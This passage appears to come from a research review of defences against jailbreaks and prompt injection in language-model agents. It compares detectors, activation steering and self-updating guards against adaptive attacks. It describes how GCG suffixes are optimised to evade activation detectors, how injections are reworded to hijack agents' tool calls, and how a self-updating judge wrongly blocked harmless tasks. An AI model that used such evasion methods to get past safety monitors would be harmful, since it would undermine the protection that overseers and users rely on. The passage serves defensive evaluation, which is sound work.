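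Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can provide, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard suits a provider facing determined attackers, but a company whose main problem is casual misuse may still benefit from making attacks slower.

The best defence would be one that attackers couldn't evade without spoiling their attack. A detector of a single harmfulness direction would achieve this if a model could give harmful answers only when its activations pointed along that direction. Bailey and colleagues' results count against that condition for ordinary harmful text. But when they evaded detectors of SQL, a language for querying databases, the model still wrote SQL and made more mistakes. Evasion may therefore weaken an attack more when the answer has to be technically correct.

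### Adaptive attacks on detectors

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared adaptive attacks on five detectors, including their own, MTK, which Tehabsim and colleagues found weak against one type of suffix. At every layer, MTK ranks stored harmful and harmless prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. It flags the new prompt if these ranks, taken across the layers, look unusual for a harmless request.

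Of the other four, HiddenDetect is the closest to a fixed-direction defence. It measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's activations and a refusal vector. For each detector, the researchers extended GCG to also try to avoid detection. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that both got a harmful answer and escaped detection.

| Detector | What it reads | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
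|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal vector | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | Position relative to a learned "safe" region | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | Last-layer activations, through a small classifier | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | Ranks of stored prompts across layers | 17% | 13% |

The four earlier detectors average 74%. In a separate test, HiddenDetect, which reads one fixed vector, caught 83% of ordinary GCG attacks but only 4% of the adaptive ones on Llama-2-7B and none on Vicuna-7B.

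MTK's result is harder to interpret because the attack couldn't optimise against MTK's score directly. The score is based on a ranking, which doesn't change smoothly with small changes to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead used three substitute goals, such as moving the activations closer to those of harmless prompts. They tried nine weightings of each on Llama-2-7B, and no more than 19% of attacks succeeded undetected at any weighting.

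This could mean that MTK is hard to evade, or that the substitutes guided the attacks poorly. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that search over text, which can use a score without its gradient. Zhang and colleagues' three attacks on MTK all rely on gradients. Researchers testing their own defence also have an interest in seeing it survive, and a weak attack can produce the same results as a strong defence. Nasr and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because their argument depended on breaking the defences they chose.

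The models are old. The suffix attacks that MTK missed in Tehabsim and colleagues' test suggest that an attacker may not need to adapt.

### Adaptive attacks on steering

An attacker can evade a detector by lowering its score enough, but to defeat steering they have to make the model misbehave despite it, which could be harder. Chen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with the defence they trained on simulated jailbreaks. Against this defence, ordinary GCG attacks had a mean harmfulness score of 7.1 out of 100. The score rose to 12.6 when GCG optimised its suffixes against the defended model, and to 15.5 when it also used the defence's own network to find prompts that are hard to correct. With no defence, GCG reached 63.3. However, this defence's steering direction isn't fixed, and Chen and colleagues tried only variants of GCG.

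CounterSteer does use a fixed direction, and Russinovich tested it against a wider range of attackers. It protects AI agents from prompt injections. To find the direction, Russinovich takes the difference in mean activations between cases where the model followed a hidden instruction and cases where it resisted one. He keeps the direction only if steering along it changes how often the model follows such instructions. While the agent reads the output of a tool, CounterSteer subtracts the direction from every token of that output:

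h' = ‖h‖ · (h − s·d̂) / ‖h − s·d̂‖

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, s is the strength at that layer, and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation. The formula moves the activation away from the direction and then restores its length. CounterSteer has no gate for an attacker to evade. It can stay on all the time because it changes only the tool output, not the user's request.

On a fixed set of attacks from AgentDojo, CounterSteer cut the share that took control of the agent from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters. The models kept 93% to 100% of their success on ordinary tasks, but performance fell more when agents had to reason about the steered text. On one model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions inside tool output fell by 10.8 percentage points.

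The adaptive tests covered two classes of attack. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose. In parameter manipulation, it calls the right tool but with a value the attacker supplied. Russinovich tried 24 framings of the hidden instruction on each of 18 samples per class, and counted a sample as broken if any framing worked. With CounterSteer applied to gpt-oss-20b, the search broke 3 of the 18 tool-hijack samples. The table shows the results for parameter manipulation.

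| Defence | Samples broken | Single attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune (removes parts of the model's stored context) | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign (fine-tunes the model) | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the success rate of single attempts, but on most samples at least one of the 24 attempts still succeeded. The 95% confidence intervals for this share are wide because there were so few samples, but they don't overlap: about 49% to 88% for CounterSteer and 1% to 26% for SecAlign. SecAlign had an advantage because its training data covered these kinds of framing, so its result doesn't show how it would handle new ones. CounterSteer's fitting data also covered many of them. Under a stricter definition of success, in which the agent must reproduce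 the attacker's exact text, attacks on CounterSteer succeeded on only 1 of the 18 parameter samples.

The better result, for tool hijacks, also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. About 0.7% of single attempts worked. By the earlier formula, 24 independent attempts at that rate would break 16% of samples, close to the 3 in 18 observed, and 240 attempts would break about 80%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so these calculated percentages are only rough estimates.

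Russinovich attributes the weakness to the model settling on the manipulated value in its own reasoning, after it reads the tool output. Probes on the hidden instruction barely predicted whether the model would use the attacker's value (AUC 0.53), while probes at the point where the model wrote the value reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.90. He then added steering while the model was writing, but the search still broke 11 of 18 samples. He therefore sees the problem as a limit of this kind of steering, "not a fitting failure".

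CounterSteer did better in other tests. An attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, down from 67.3% without a defence, and 18.8% of the time on Qwen3-30B, down from 73.0%. On gpt-oss-20b, most of the remaining successes came from the attacker's unmodified starting texts, and rewriting added only about three percentage points. An attacker who had the exact vector and could compute gradients through the defended model succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases, but this attack may have been weak, since it did no better than a plain injection on the undefended model. Russinovich didn't test text optimised to score low along the direction, which is the most obvious attack on a fixed vector, or give the rewriting attacker more than six rounds.

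### What updating buys

If a defence is vulnerable because it stays fixed, a developer can keep updating it. Le and colleagues' defence, also called Self-Evolving Defense, does this without changing the model's weights. After each task, a judge model checks what the agent did. If the result was harmful, the system turns the failure into a short written rule, and it adds relevant rules to the agent's instructions on later tasks.

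They compared it with fixed defences under AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two attacks that revise their prompts. SafeHarbor, one of the fixed defences, looks up rules in a stored collection. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
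| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

Le and colleagues write that a fixed guard fails in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapts, but that figure describes the milder of the two attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The stronger attack succeeded against that model more than nine times in ten. Both attacks were much less effective on the other two models. The benefit of updating the guard varies just as much, from a large gain on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to less than two percentage points over SafeHarbor in two of the six comparisons.

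Another test measured how much the defence gains from continuing to add rules. On GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% when the researchers froze the rules after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they kept adding rules. A fixed defence can therefore provide much of the benefit of an updated one if it has already learned from the attacker it faces. The first 100 requests came from the same attack, so the test doesn't show how the frozen rules would handle a different one.

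*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial safety classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that the company Sangfor retrains whenever its staff confirm a new threat. The classifier's F1 score on misinformation about territorial sovereignty, a new category of harmful content and not a jailbreak, rose from 21.6 in the original version to 99.0 after the update aimed at that threat. Its scores on three new jailbreak techniques also rose, from between 58 and 84 to between 97 and 98.

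Updates helped much less against threats they didn't target. For jailbreaks that disguise requests in mathematical symbols, the score rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five updates aimed at other threats, then to 97.0 after the sixth update, which targeted this technique. AlphaSteer showed a similar pattern when Chen and colleagues added attack families to its fitting data one at a time. Ming and colleagues tested how well the classifier recognises further examples of a known threat, but not whether an attacker could adapt to the updated version.

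### What updating costs

An update at Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. People spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples in five hours, and checking them takes another three. In the shortest updates, training then takes about six hours on eight H100 graphics processors. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a low-resource language, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages.

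Updating also creates new risks. If a system learns from whatever users send, an attacker can send material meant to corrupt what it learns. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step partly to prevent this. Le and colleagues' judge sometimes marked legitimate work as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. On harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, the agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7% with frozen rules and to 63.1% with continued updates. The method also learns only from attacks that have already succeeded.

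Refitting a direction would be a much faster form of training. AlphaSteer takes 90 seconds to fit once the data are ready, and Russinovich needs one to 2.3 hours to collect activations and fit CounterSteer. But even an instant refit would save Sangfor only about six of the 16 hours, because someone would still have to confirm the threat and produce and check the examples. CounterSteer also takes longer to test than to fit. One benchmark run on the largest model took about 12 hours.

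Moving only the threshold takes even less work, but it helps only if attacks still score differently from harmless requests. An adaptive attacker tries to remove that difference, and a lower threshold then mostly adds false alarms. Refitting the direction can find a new difference, though the attacker can adapt again. Bailey and colleagues let a defender retrain a probe on the latest attacks for more than 70 rounds, and the attacker got past it each time. Their attacker had full access to the model, so refitting may hold up better against attackers who see only the model's answers. Neither Le and colleagues nor Ming and colleagues included a refitted direction in their comparisons.
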